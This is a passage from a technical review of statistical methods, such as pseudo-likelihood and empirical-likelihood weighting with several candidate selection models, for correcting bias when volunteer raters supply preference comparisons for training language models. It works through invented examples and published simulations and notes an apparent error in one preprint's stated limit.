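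A valid instrument may also be too weak to give a precise estimate. Lee and colleagues treated 50,000 Korean health-screening records as a population and simulated volunteering that depended on the outcome, the logarithm of a blood-fat measurement. Their estimate had a standard deviation of 0.056 when sex, cholesterol and hemoglobin were the instruments, and 0.158 when the only instrument was age, which was only weakly related to the outcome.

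The results of Wang and colleagues are more encouraging. In one setting, selection depended on both covariates and the outcome, and none of their three candidate models was complete. With 5,000 people in the population and 100 in the probability sample, the covariates-only candidate had a bias of 0.47 when used alone, and the two that included the outcome had biases of 0.09 and 0.08. Using all three together reduced the bias to 0.03. In another setting, where the selection formula changed with the sign of the outcome, the combined bias was 0.01. But the outcome model, which the analyst fits on the probability sample, was correct in both settings, and the theory does not guarantee such small biases when every candidate is wrong.

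A correct candidate model can do worse than an incorrect one. In a simulation based on 113,549 respondents to an American arts survey, selection depended on one regional covariate and on how important people considered arts organizations. The model with exactly those two variables was less accurate than one with the wrong regional covariate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the correct covariate carried too little information because it had only two values and a small effect.

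For preferences about length, a user's stored instruction to keep answers short might serve as an instrument. A developer's register could include this instruction, and it is surely related to the preference. However, people who change their settings may also be more likely to volunteer as raters, which would make the instrument invalid.

### Working without a register

A developer that draws its sample from a national panel has no register. Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, fit the selection model by choosing the $\phi$s that maximize

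$$\sum_{i \in B} \log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i} + \sum_{i \in A} d_i \log(1-\pi_i),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of users that person $i$ in the probability sample represents. With a register, the second sum would run over every user and the expression would be the ordinary log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that exactly these people volunteered. Because the probability sample only estimates that sum, the expression is called a pseudo-likelihood. For a logistic model, the maximum satisfies

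$$\sum_{i \in B} x_i = \sum_{i \in A} d_i \pi_i x_i ,$$

so the model has to predict the actual number of raters of each kind. For example, let the probability sample contain 500 occasional and 500 frequent users, each representing ten people, and let there be 500 occasional and 1,000 frequent raters. Then $500 = 10 \times 500 \times \pi$ for occasional users, which gives 0.1, and the same calculation gives 0.2 for frequent ones.

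It is tempting to pool the two samples and model which one each person came from, but Chen and colleagues warn that this estimates the wrong probability. In the example, half of the pooled occasional users and two thirds of the frequent ones are raters. Weights of 2 and 1.5 would only reduce the estimated share from 53.3% to 52%. Savitsky, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Combining Probability and Nonprobability Samples Under Unknown Overlaps*, show how to convert the pooled probability. If both samples can reach the whole population, it equals

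$$\frac{\pi_B}{\pi_B + \pi_A},$$

where $\pi_A$ is the chance of entering the probability sample and $\pi_B$ the chance of becoming a rater. Since $\pi_A$ is 0.1, pooled probabilities of one half and two thirds correspond to selection probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, as they should.

Savitsky and colleagues also criticize the pseudo-likelihood as a noisy approximation. Leedy and Kim (2026), in *Data integration using propensity score weighting under missing at random*, agree that it may not make the best use of the data, though it gives the right answer in large samples. They instead model the chance that a person who is in at least one of the samples is a rater.

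Another option is to keep the equation of Wang, Yang and Kim but estimate the register totals from the probability sample. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples*, note that this approach and the pseudo-likelihood give different estimates, although both are correct in large samples if the selection model is correct. Estimated totals can be a poor substitute for register totals when a candidate model includes the preference. If the probability sample in the earlier example puts frequent users at 49% of the population instead of 50%, the weights become 11 and 3, and the estimated share falls from 50% to 45%. A sample of 1,000 people could easily be wrong about the share of frequent users by three points, which would shift the estimate by about 15 points.

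An analyst can include the preference without dropping a covariate if the probability sample records it. Chen, Li and Wu assume that the sample lacks the outcome, but the method of Wang, Yang and Kim uses a sample that includes the preference. The analyst can then treat the preference as one more covariate in the pseudo-likelihood. This adds the missing equation, which requires the predicted number of raters who prefer the longer answer to equal the actual number. In the preference-driven population, the prediction is $10 \times 500 \times 0.3$, or 1,500, and a candidate model that includes both frequency of use and the preference recovers the right probabilities.

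But the weighted raters then do little more than reproduce what the probability sample already showed on the comparison used for fitting. Any bias from people who refused the survey also enters the weights. Wang and colleagues allow other estimating equations under certain conditions, but their margins of error leave out uncertainty in the fitted candidate models. Leaving it out would no longer be safe, because the fit now depends on perhaps 1,000 answers.

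The R package *nonprobsvy* (Chrostowski, Chlebicki and Beręsewicz, 2025) can fit a covariates-only candidate. It uses the pseudo-likelihood by default, and the option `est_method="gee"` matches covariate totals instead. The package assumes that outcomes are missing at random, so the analyst has to solve the equations for the other candidates separately.

### Users who can never become raters

All these methods require every user to have some chance of becoming a rater. This requirement can fail when a rating task exists only in English, a company hires in only a few countries, or a platform bars people under 18. Anthropic's crowd workers in 2022 all lived in the United States, so its users elsewhere apparently had no chance. Weighting cannot represent excluded users, because none of them are among the raters. *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018) notes that weighting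 would fail even if the analyst knew every rater's selection probability exactly. Extending the raters' preferences to the excluded group would rest on belief instead of evidence.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 occasional users read only Portuguese and the rating page is in English. Of these, 800 prefer the longer answer, as do 1,200 of the other 4,000 occasional users. Everyone who can read the page volunteers with probability 0.1. Weighting by frequency of use makes the occasional raters, 30% of whom prefer the longer answer, represent all 5,000 occasional users. The estimate is 45% instead of 50%, even though the weighted raters match the register.

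The problem becomes visible when language is added to the covariates. The register lists 1,000 Portuguese readers, but none of the raters read Portuguese, so their weighted total is zero whatever the weights and the equations have no solution. The developer can then either narrow the user population to people who read English, or take the Portuguese readers' preferences from the probability sample, which would contain about 100 of them, and combine the two groups. The raters represent 90% of users, of whom 46.7% prefer the longer answer. Of the other 10%, 80% prefer it, so the combined share is 50%. The second option works only for comparisons that people in the probability sample answer.

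Weighting requires everyone to have some chance of being selected, but that chance can be small. Savitsky and colleagues separate the chance that a person is within reach of the volunteer sample, for instance by having broadband, from the chance that someone within reach takes part. If a chatbot shows its feedback buttons to a random half of users and a fifth of those click, everyone's selection probability is 0.1 and weighting can work. *Data integration of non-probability and probability samples with deterministic predictive mean matching* (2024) simulated both random and fixed gaps in coverage, and only the fixed gaps violated the requirement.

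Screening raters by their opinions is harder to correct for. If a company rejects every applicant who disagrees with its researchers, people with certain tastes have no chance of becoming raters, and no covariate in a register would reveal their exclusion.

### Candidates for paid crowds, arena voters and feedback clicks

The right candidates depend on how people become raters. These are untested suggestions for three common kinds, including voters on public "arena" websites, where anyone can compare answers from anonymous models:

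| Raters | Covariates-only candidate | Candidate with the preference | Covariate it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid crowd | Country, employment, frequency of use | Country, employment, preference | Frequency of use |
| Arena voters | Frequency of use, technical job | One covariate and the preference | Each covariate in turn |
| Feedback clicks | Frequency of use, device | Frequency of use, strength of preference | Device |

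Paid workers first join a platform and then choose a task. *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples* (2023) describes a similar process for opt-in panels, where the chance of signing up is unknown but the researcher controls the later draw. On a crowd-work site, both chances are unknown, and the selection probability is their product. Pay and free time probably matter more at both stages than frequency of chatbot use does, so it is reasonable to leave that covariate out. If the company screened its workers for agreement with its own rankings, the analyst could add a candidate model that uses this agreement, but both samples would then have to answer the screening questions.

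For arena voters, neither covariate is safe to omit, since heavy users and people with technical jobs are both more likely to know that such sites exist. The analyst can write one candidate model for each omission, as Wang, Yang and Kim did in their simulation. But if both covariates and the preference affect who becomes a rater, every candidate will be wrong.

Feedback clicks need a different formula, because very pleased and very annoyed users probably both click more than indifferent ones. A yes-or-no preference doesn't capture how strongly people feel, so both samples would have to record that strength, and the formula would need a term such as its square. Lee and colleagues simulated selection that depended on the square of the outcome and applied the method of Liu and colleagues, which assumes a straight-line effect. The method only reduced the bias from 0.38 to 0.16, although its model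 of the outcome was also wrong. The formula for clicks may be able to leave out device, since people reading on a phone might prefer shorter answers but see the same buttons as everyone else.

The analyst should write down the candidate models before looking at the weighted results, because the choice of models can move the estimate by tens of points. Keeping the set small also helps, because each model adds a condition that the final weights must satisfy.

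## Calculating the weights with empirical likelihood

Each fitted candidate model gives every rater a selection probability. Wang and colleagues look for a single set of weights that matches the probability sample for all the candidate models at once. Many sets do, so they choose the most even one. This technique is called empirical likelihood. *An empirical likelihood approach to reduce selection bias in voluntary samples* (Kim and Morikawa, 2022) had already applied it to volunteers whose selection depends on the outcome, but it used only one selection model and required the assumption that this model was correct.

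### The three steps

The first step is to fit the candidates to the register, which gives rater $i$ a selection probability $\pi_{ki}$ under candidate $k$.

In the second step, the analyst fits an outcome model, $f(y \mid x; \beta)$, which describes how preferences are distributed among people with covariates $x$. It uses only the probability sample, and the best $\beta$ is the one that maximizes

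$$\sum_{i \in A} d_i \log f(y_i \mid x_i; \beta).$$

In the invented population, this just means finding the share who prefer the longer answer among occasional and frequent users. A typical random sample of 1,000 would give 40% and 60%. The analyst then uses the outcome model to predict the average selection probability of all $N$ users under each candidate:

$$\bar{\pi}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E\{\pi_k(x_i, Y) \mid x_i; \hat\beta\}.$$

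Under the correct candidate model, people who prefer the longer answer volunteer with probability 0.3 and everyone else with probability 0.1. The expected probability is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18 for an occasional user and 0.22 for a frequent user. Each group makes up half of the register, so the average is 0.20.

The third step gives each rater a weight $p_i$. The weights maximize

$$\sum_{i \in B} \log p_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} p_i = 1, \qquad \sum_{i \in B} p_i \pi_{ki} = \bar{\pi}_k \quad (k = 1, \dots, K),$$

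and the estimated share of users who prefer the longer answer is $\sum_{i \in B} p_i y_i$.

Wang and colleagues call the last set of conditions bias-calibration constraints. People with high selection probabilities are overrepresented among the raters, so the raters' unweighted average probability is too high. In the example it is 0.25, because 1,500 raters have a probability of 0.3 and 500 have a probability of 0.1. The constraint lowers the weighted average to 0.20.

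Without these constraints, the sum of logarithms is largest when all weights are equal. It falls without limit as any weight approaches zero, so every rater's weight is positive. Sometimes no solution exists. For example, if all the raters preferred the longer answer, they would all have a probability of 0.3, and no weights could bring the average down to 0.20.

### Why a correct candidate gives the right weights

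The weights have a simple form, which comes from the method of Lagrange multipliers. Attach a multiplier $\mu$ to the condition that the weights add up to one and a multiplier $n_B\lambda_k$ to the constraint for candidate $k$, where $n_B$ is the number of raters. At the maximum,

$$\frac{1}{p_i} = \mu + n_B \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k(\pi_{ki} - \bar{\pi}_k).$$

Multiplying both sides by $p_i$ and adding over all raters gives $n_B$ on the left. On the right, the constraints make everything vanish except $\mu$, so $\mu = n_B$ and

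$$p_i = \frac{1}{n_B} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k(\pi_{ki} - \bar{\pi}_k)}.$$

The analyst has to find the $K$ multipliers that satisfy the $K$ constraints.

Now suppose that candidate 1 is correct. Set its multiplier to $1/\bar{\pi}_1$ and all the others to zero. The second denominator becomes $\pi_{1i}/\bar{\pi}_1$, so

$$p_i = \frac{\bar{\pi}_1}{n_B\,\pi_{1i}}.$$

These are inverse-probability weights, scaled to add up to about one. They also satisfy the constraints of the wrong candidates, apart from chance error. Each user becomes a rater with probability $\pi_{1i}$, so dividing by $\pi_{1i}$ makes a sum over the raters match, on average, the same sum over the whole population:

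$$E\left[\sum_{i \in B} \frac{\pi_{ki} - \bar{\pi}_k}{\pi_{1i}}\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\pi_{ki} - \bar{\pi}_k) = 0.$$

The last step holds because $\bar{\pi}_k$ is the population average of candidate $k$'s probabilities, whether or not that candidate describes how people volunteer. The problem has only one solution as long as no candidate equals a combination of the others. In large samples, the correct candidate's multiplier therefore tends to one over that candidate's mean probability, and the other multipliers tend to zero.

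In the example, the single constraint for the correct candidate is

$$\frac{1{,}500 \times 0.1}{1 + 0.1\lambda} = \frac{500 \times 0.1}{1 - 0.1\lambda},$$

and its solution is $\lambda = 5$, which is 1/0.2. A rater who prefers the shorter answer gets a weight of 0.2/(2,000 × 0.1), or 0.001, and one who prefers the longer answer gets 0.00033. The 500 raters in the first group and the 1,500 in the second each carry half of the total weight. The corrected share is 50%, down from 75%.

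Adding the wrong candidate, in which only frequency of use matters, does not change the weights. This candidate gives occasional users a probability of 0.18 and frequent users 0.22, so its constraint requires each group to have half of the total weight. The 300 occasional raters who prefer the shorter answer and the 600 who prefer the longer one already have a combined weight of 300 × 0.001 + 600 × 0.00033, or one half. The second multiplier is therefore zero.

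### The limit printed in the preprint

Wang and colleagues instead state in their preprint that all the multipliers tend to zero, including that of the correct candidate. This can't be right when selection is biased, because zero multipliers would give every rater the same weight and leave the estimate in the example at 75%. Zero is the usual limit in empirical likelihood when the sample already represents the population, which may be how it got into the paper.

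Leedy and Kim prove a limit for a related method that assumes preferences are missing at random, and it agrees with the derivation above. Their multiplier on the selection probability tends to one, and the multipliers on the covariates tend to zero. The first tends to one instead of one over the mean because their weights sum to the population size.

The slip matters for anyone who programs the margin of error. The variance formula depends on how much the estimate changes with errors in $\bar{\pi}_k$, and this sensitivity depends on the multipliers. The preprint's instruction to insert the fitted multipliers is correct. Inserting the printed limit of zero gives the same sensitivity in the running example, but not in general. For instance, suppose occasional users volunteer with probability 0.1 if they prefer the shorter answer and 0.3 if they prefer the longer, and frequent users volunteer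 at twice those rates. If $\bar{\pi}$ is too high by 0.01, the estimated share is too high by about 2.4 points. A formula with zero multipliers would put this at 1.8 points and make the margin of error about 22% too narrow.

### When the probability sample has already answered

The corrected share of 50% looks like an achievement of the weighting, but the probability sample had already given the same figure. To see why, let a candidate assign probability $a$ to people who prefer the shorter answer and $b$ to those who prefer the longer, so that $\pi_i = a + (b-a)y_i$. Write $\hat\theta$ for the weighted share among the raters and $\hat m$ for the share that the outcome model predicts across the register. The constraint is then

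$$a + (b-a)\,\hat\theta = a + (b-a)\,\hat m,$$

and so $\hat\theta = \hat m$ whenever $a$ and $b$ differ. The raters' answers have dropped out. The estimate is the probability sample's own, adjusted to the register's mix of occasional and frequent users.

The estimate also no longer depends on the selection probabilities. The preference-only candidate, with its incorrect probabilities of 0.075 and 0.2, gave an estimate of 28% with inverse-probability weights. It gives 50% under the empirical likelihood constraint, because the probability sample supplies the target.

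Any errors in the probability sample also carry over to the estimate. If refusals raise that sample's share to 55%, the corrected share is 55% too. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about three points, however many raters there are.

The cancellation is exact only when the preference is a yes-or-no answer and at least one candidate selection model depends only on that answer. With a graded preference, or a candidate model that mixes the preference with covariates, the raters can still contribute something, and the simulations of Wang and colleagues indicate how much.

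### What the simulations found

The simulated populations have 5,000 or 10,000 people with two covariates. The outcome is the sum of the covariates and random noise, which makes up two thirds of the outcome's variance. The probability sample has 100 or 400 people, and about 40% of the population volunteers. In the first setting, selection depends only on the covariates. In the second, it also depends on the outcome, and in the third, the selection formula changes with the outcome's sign. The researchers drew new samples 1,000 times in each setting.

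They applied the same three candidates throughout. The covariates-only candidate is correct in the first setting, and no candidate is correct in the other two. These are the mean squared errors with 5,000 people and a probability sample of 100:

| Method | Selection on covariates | Selection also on the outcome | Formula changes with the outcome's sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the probability sample | 0.0612 | 0.0658 | 0.0581 |
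| Regression on the probability sample | 0.0397 | 0.0424 | 0.0426 |
| Covariates-only candidate | 0.0017 | 0.2183 | 0.3488 |
| First covariate and outcome | 0.0392 | 0.0595 | 0.0498 |
| Second covariate and outcome | 0.0391 | 0.0597 | 0.0641 |
| All three candidates | 0.0383 | 0.0384 | 0.0388 |

The regression in the second row ignores the volunteers. It uses the 100 people in the probability sample to predict the outcome from the covariates, then averages the predictions over the register. When selection depends on the outcome, the full method has an error of 0.0384, about 9% lower than the regression's 0.0424. The regression would have reached the same error with a probability sample of 110 people, so adding roughly 2,000 volunteers helped about as much as adding ten random respondents.

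With 400 people in the probability sample, the gain is smaller. In the population of 5,000, the method's error is 4% lower than the regression's in the second setting and 3% lower in the third. In the first, it is 2% higher, which could be due to chance.

Volunteers can contribute more when selection depends only on covariates. The covariates-only candidate is then correct, and its error is 0.0017, less than a twentieth of the full method's 0.0383. But when selection depends on the outcome, its error rises to 0.218, five times the regression's. Methods that assume outcomes are missing at random, such as the pseudo-likelihood of Chen, Li and Wu, were also biased in both settings.

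In the first setting, the full method does much worse than the covariates-only candidate, even though it includes that candidate. The multipliers of the two wrong candidates should tend to zero there, but their constraints still have to hold exactly. The targets come from an outcome model that the researchers fitted to 100 people, and errors in those targets pass into the weights. The guarantee concerns bias in large samples, and protecting against a wrong selection model loses most of the precision that the volunteers could have provided.

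When all three candidate selection models are wrong, the previous algebra suggests that the estimate's accuracy depends mostly on having a correct outcome model. The bias from a wrong selection model also depends on whether the part it misses affects the outcome. Lee and colleagues tested a method that assumes a straight-line effect of one covariate on selection when the true effect was curved. The bias was 0.0006 when the outcome was unrelated to the missed curve and 0.115 when it was related.

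The main simulation by Lee and colleagues also suggests the value of asking random people directly. The probability sample had 2,000 people but recorded only their covariates, and about 1,500 volunteers supplied the outcome. Selection depended on the outcome, so the volunteers' average was 0.71 too low, and weighting on covariates still left it 0.55 too low. Their new method, which relies on an instrument, reduced the bias to 0.007, with a standard deviation of 0.092. If the 2,000 random people had answered the question themselves, their average would have had a standard error of about 0.03.

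Wang and colleagues also test a version that requires the volunteers' weighted covariate means to match the register's. This usually reduces the error slightly. In the second setting above, the error falls from 0.0384 to 0.0381, but in one larger population it rises from 0.0091 to 0.0105.

The margins of error are fairly reliable in these simulations. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in 93.1% to 95.6% of runs. The lowest figure comes from the second setting with 5,000 people, where the formula understates the variance by 11%. With 10,000 people and the same probability sample of 100, the intervals contained the true value in 94.9% of runs. The formula leaves out the randomness of volunteering, which the researchers suggest was too large to ignore in the smaller population.

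### The arts survey and its age groups

The second test uses real answers from the American arts survey and treats its respondents as the population. On average, they rated the importance of arts organizations before the pandemic at 4.438 on a scale from 1 to 5. The probability sample has 1,000 people, and the selection formula makes about 37.5% of the population volunteers.

For the whole population, the method is almost as precise as the probability sample alone, so adding about 42,000 volunteers did not make the estimate more precise. But within each of the four age groups, the method is more precise than the probability sample. Wang and colleagues show this gain in charts, without giving numbers, and say they have no theoretical explanation for it.

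A likely explanation is that the constraints tie the overall average to the probability sample but leave the averages of subgroups free. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 invented users are programmers and 700 of them prefer the longer answer. On average, 210 of those 700 become raters, along with 30 of the other 300, so the raw share of programmer raters who prefer the longer answer is 87.5%. Each of the 210 has a weight of 0.00033 and each of the 30 has a weight of 0.001, so the two groups carry 0.07 and 0.03 of the total weight. The corrected share is therefore 70%, which matches the true share among programmers.

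The probability sample of 1,000 people includes only about 100 programmers, and its estimate for them has a margin of error of nine points. The weighted raters' estimate has a margin of just under eight. If the population and the pool of raters were 100 times as large and the probability sample stayed the same size, the raters' margin would shrink to about 2.7 points, while the probability sample's would remain at nine. Most of the raters' remaining error would come from the overall share, which would still be estimated from 1,000 people.

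This works only if programmers volunteer at the same rates as other people with the same preference. The arts test met the corresponding condition because its selection formula did not include age, but the condition isn't guaranteed to hold for real raters. If programmers who like short answers were especially likely to volunteer, the same weights would produce a wrong estimate of programmers' preferences, even though the overall share would still be 50%.

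The people in the test were also unusual. According to Leedy and Kim, cultural organizations invited their own members and social media followers to take the survey, and 85% of those who responded this way were White, compared with 63% of US adults. An average of 4.4 out of 5 leaves little room for disagreement, so the test provides less evidence about preferences on which users are evenly split.

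Leedy and Kim used the same survey to estimate what share of people had attended a classical music event. They weighted 4,000 volunteers on all the demographic variables and the answers to nearly 50 other questions, using the probability sample of 1,000 only for its covariates. Their estimate had a bias of 0.004 and a standard error of 0.013, compared with a standard error of 0.018 for an estimate from the probability sample's own answers to the music question. Volunteers can give a more accurate estimate than a probability sample, even when the sample includes answers to the question, but only if the covariates explain nearly all of the selection. A developer's register would rarely include covariates this detailed about its users' tastes.

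### What the guarantee requires

The weights remove selection bias in large samples if one candidate selection model is correct, its fitted parameters are accurate, the outcome model is correct, and every user has some chance of volunteering. Wang and colleagues also assume that the register covers everyone, that the probability sample is a tiny part of the population, and that the volunteers are a substantial part of it. Few pools of raters are large enough to meet the last assumption.

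They find the outcome model the easier assumption to accept because they can test it on the probability sample, which contains both covariates and preferences. Nobody can test a selection model this directly. With a sample of 1,000, however, the test will reveal only fairly large errors in the outcome model.

The effect of an error in the outcome model depends on the candidate selection model. In the population where frequent users volunteer at twice the rates of occasional ones, the true average selection probability is 0.31. An analyst who leaves frequency of use out of the outcome model would predict that 50% of each group prefers the longer answer, and would therefore set the target at 0.30. Even with the correct selection probabilities, the estimated share would be 47.6% instead of 50%. The same omission would do no harm with a candidate that includes only the preference, because its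 target depends only on the overall share.

An analyst who doubts the outcome model could do without it. The probability sample records both $x$ and $y$, so its weighted average of $\pi_k(x_i, y_i)$ also estimates the target. In the last example, this estimate would average 0.31. The published method doesn't include this variant, which would lose the precision gained by combining the outcome model with the register. In the simulations, that precision accounts for the difference between the first two rows of the table.

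### A later version for missing answers

Cho, Kim and Qiu (2025), in *Multiple bias calibration for valid statistical inference under nonignorable nonresponse*, adapt the idea to studies where some people's answers are missing. The covariates are available for everyone, and a small validation sample with no missing answers can replace the probability sample. A developer with a register is in the same position, because the users who never became raters are the people whose answers are missing.

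One difference is that all the constraints share a single target, the overall response rate, which the method estimates along with the weights. For this to work, every candidate must predict the correct average response rate, even if it mispredicts who responds. Cho and colleagues enforce this by adding a constant to the formula of each candidate that includes the outcome. They choose the constant so that the average prediction, computed with the outcome model, equals the observed rate.

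The mismatch that the weights correct can also reveal a wrong candidate. In the population where the preference-only candidate wrongly arrives at 0.075 and 0.2, the outcome model gives it an average of 0.1375, but only 11% of users volunteered. A probability sample of 1,000 would put the average within about 0.004 of 0.1375, so an analyst could see that the candidate is wrong. Passing this check doesn't prove a candidate right, though. In the population where preference alone drives selection, the frequency-only candidate is wrong but still predicts exactly the correct 20%.

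Cho and colleagues also show that no single candidate has to be correct if the true selection probability is a weighted average of the candidates. They recommend computing margins of error with the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on many random resamples of the data, because their variance formula requires knowing which candidate is correct. The bootstrap also accounts for the uncertainty in the fitted candidates.

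Their simulations have 2,000 people, of whom about 70% respond, and a validation sample of 200. They try four response patterns. One of the candidates is correct in three, and none is correct in the fourth. The combined method's root mean squared error is between 0.043 and 0.045 in all four. The errors of single candidates range from 0.022 when the candidate is correct to 0.103 when it is wrong, and in the worst case a single candidate's 95% intervals contain the true value only 6% of the time.

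But a regression fitted on the validation sample alone has an error of 0.045. As in the simulations of Wang and colleagues, the much larger incomplete sample adds almost nothing if the outcome is measured in a small complete sample and the regression model is correct.

Cho and colleagues also tried the method on a US health survey of 5,055 people, 28% of whom had no body-fat scan. They hid the body mass index of the people without scans and tried to recover the true average. The combined method's interval contained the true average, while the interval from the covariates-only model did not. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single dataset.

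Cho and colleagues also offer a procedure for when there is no validation sample. It fits the outcome model to the people who responded, computes the weights, refits the outcome model with those weights, and repeats until the results stop changing. A developer could in principle use it with only a register and its raters. They tested it in a simulation but left the proof that it works in large samples to future work. It would depend entirely on the assumptions about who volunteers, with no random sample to check them against.

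## Applying the weights to comparisons the probability sample never rated

Once a random sample has answered a comparison, the self-selected raters can add little to the overall result. But a preference dataset holds far more comparisons than a random sample can answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Having 1,000 randomly chosen people rate all of them would take 233 million ratings. In an ordinary survey, the same people could rate 30 comparisons each, for a total of 30,000 ratings.

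In the practical design, the volunteers and the probability sample both rate a small set of comparisons. The analyst models how selection depends on those answers, computes one weight for each volunteer, and applies it to the volunteer's other ratings. Apart from estimates for small subgroups, this is the only use of the method in which volunteers add much, because only they rated the other comparisons. Wang and colleagues tested their weights on the outcome used to build them, so evidence on whether such weights work for other comparisons has to come from related work.

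The design needs raters who have answered the shared comparisons and a dataset that records who rated what. Anthropic's early public dataset has 169,352 comparisons but doesn't link them to individual raters, so an analyst can't weight them. PRISM identifies its raters, but each prompt has only one rater, so its owners would have to bring the raters back to answer a common set of comparisons.

### When the weights carry over

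In the invented population of 10,000 users, half prefer the longer of two answers. They volunteer with probability 0.3 and everyone else with probability 0.1. Let this be the shared comparison. The raters also judge a second pair, a friendly answer and a matter-of-fact one, which the probability sample never sees. Suppose 80% of the people who like the longer answer prefer the friendly one, as do 30% of the rest:

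| Choice on the shared comparison | Users | Users who prefer the friendly answer | Raters | Raters who prefer the friendly answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 5,000 | 4,000 (80%) | 1,500 | 1,200 (80%) |
| Shorter | 5,000 | 1,500 (30%) | 500 | 150 (30%) |
| All | 10,000 | 5,500 (55%) | 2,000 | 1,350 (67.5%) |

The raw share is 67.5%, even though volunteering has nothing directly to do with friendliness. The empirical likelihood weights from the shared comparison are 0.00033 for a rater who chose the longer answer and 0.001 for one who chose the shorter. Applied to the second comparison, these weights give the correct share of 55% (1,200 × 0.00033 + 150 × 0.001). The reward model's score gap falls from 0.73 to 0.20.

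The result is also fairly precise. If all 2,000 raters judge the second pair and the probability sample has 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 2.7 points. Asking those 1,000 people directly would give a margin of 3.1 points. A one-point error in the probability sample's share for length moves the friendliness estimate by only half a point, because the two groups differ by 50 points on friendliness.

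This works because, within each row of the table, the raters like the friendly answer exactly as often as users do. Write $s$ for a person's answers to the shared comparisons, $z$ for the answer to an unshared one, and $\delta = 1$ if the person becomes a rater. The condition is

$$P(\delta = 1 \mid x, s, z) = P(\delta = 1 \mid x, s).$$

Preferences on the unshared comparison must be missing at random given the answers collected from both samples. Preferences may still affect selection, but only through those answers. Schonlau, van Soest and Kapteyn (2007), in *Are “Webographic” or attitudinal questions useful for adjusting estimates from Web surveys*, state the condition in terms of omitted variables, requiring that no unobserved variable both explain who is in the web sample and be related to the question of interest.

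When raters write their own prompts, the condition requires that people who gave the same answers to the shared questions be equally likely to volunteer, whatever their preferences and whatever they tend to ask about.

### When selection runs through the second comparison

Now suppose that friendliness is what attracts volunteers. People who prefer the friendly answer take part with probability 0.3 and everyone else with probability 0.1, whatever they think of length. The users are the same as before, but the raters are different:

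| Choice on the shared comparison | Raters | Raters who prefer the friendly answer | True share among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 1,300 | 1,200 (92.3%) | 80% |
| Shorter | 800 | 450 (56.3%) | 30% |
| All | 2,100 | 1,650 (78.6%) | 55% |

On the shared comparison, 61.9% of the raters prefer the long answer, when the share should be 50%. Weighting corrects this by giving each row half of the total weight. The share who prefer the friendly answer is then the average of 92.3% and 56.3%, which is 74.3%. The correction removes about four of the 24 points of error and leaves a score gap of 1.06 when it should be 0.20. Because the weighted raters match the probability sample exactly on length, the analyst sees no sign of the remaining error.

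Weighting changes how much each row counts but not the shares within it. If a fraction $q$ of the users in a row prefer the friendly answer, and they volunteer at $r$ times the rate of the others, the share among that row's raters is

$$\frac{rq}{rq + 1 - q}.$$

With $r = 3$, a true 80% becomes 92.3% and a true 30% becomes 56.3%, as in the table. The distortion disappears only if $r$ is 1 or everyone in the row agrees.

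A shared comparison that resembles the second one more closely would reduce the error but not remove it. Suppose the shared comparison is also about friendliness, and 94% of users make the same kind of choice both times: 5,500 users choose the friendly answer on the shared comparison, and 5,200 of them do so again on the second, along with 300 of the other 4,500. The weighted estimate is then 61.9%, still seven points too high.

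Robbins, Ghosh-Dastidar and Ramchand (2019), in *Blending of Probability and Non-Probability Samples*, simulated both situations with survey data on people who care for wounded or ill veterans. They treated 940 caregivers as the population, invited about 150 at random, added volunteers, and estimated the average depression score from the two samples together. When selection of the volunteers depended only on traits used in the weights, weighting each sample to be representative on its own cut the bias from 13.3% of the true average to 2.0%. When selection also depended on depression itself, the bias fell only from 24.1% to 16.5%. Adding anxiety, which had a correlation of about 0.65 with depression, to the weights reduced the bias to 11.7%. A second comparison about friendliness similarly removes part of the remaining bias here.

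### What surveys have learned from weighting on attitudes

Survey firms have weighted volunteers on attitudes as well as demographics for more than twenty years. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) used over 30,000 opt-in interviews from three vendors and 24 questions whose answers were known from high-quality federal surveys. They weighted first on age, sex, education, race and region, then added party, ideology, voter registration and whether people were evangelical Christians.

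The volunteers' answers were most biased on political engagement, by an average of 22.3 points. Demographic weighting reduced that bias by 2.9 points, and weighting that included the political variables reduced it to 10.6. The political variables made little difference to the bias on questions about family composition and slightly increased it on questions about personal finance. The average bias over all 24 questions was 8.4 points before weighting, and no procedure brought it below six, so about 70% of it remained.

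They also found that more elaborate statistical methods never improved on the simplest one by more than 0.3 points, while adding the political variables improved results by 1.4 points. Increasing the number of volunteers from 2,000 to 8,000 hardly changed the bias. For a developer deciding how to spend its money, choosing the right shared comparisons probably matters more than refining the weighting or recruiting more raters.

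*Encipher Hybrid*, the survey company SSRS's account of its own method, reports better results. The company keeps a bank of about 40 non-demographic questions and asks both samples the ones that suit the topic. The volunteers' average bias was 4.3 points with demographic weights. Mixing 75% volunteers with 25% randomly sampled respondents lowered it to 3.2, and calibrating the mixture on the extra questions lowered it to 1.8.

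Most of the first drop comes from mixing in the random sample. SSRS measures bias against that sample, so replacing a quarter of the volunteers with it lowers the bias from 4.3 to 3.2 by itself. If 1.8 is likewise three quarters of the volunteers' own bias, the extra questions cut that bias from 4.3 to about 2.4, a reduction of a little over 40%. That reduction is the relevant figure for an unshared comparison, which has no random respondents to mix in. It may be optimistic, because the procedure selects the weighting questions that best reduce bias on outcomes the random sample has answered.

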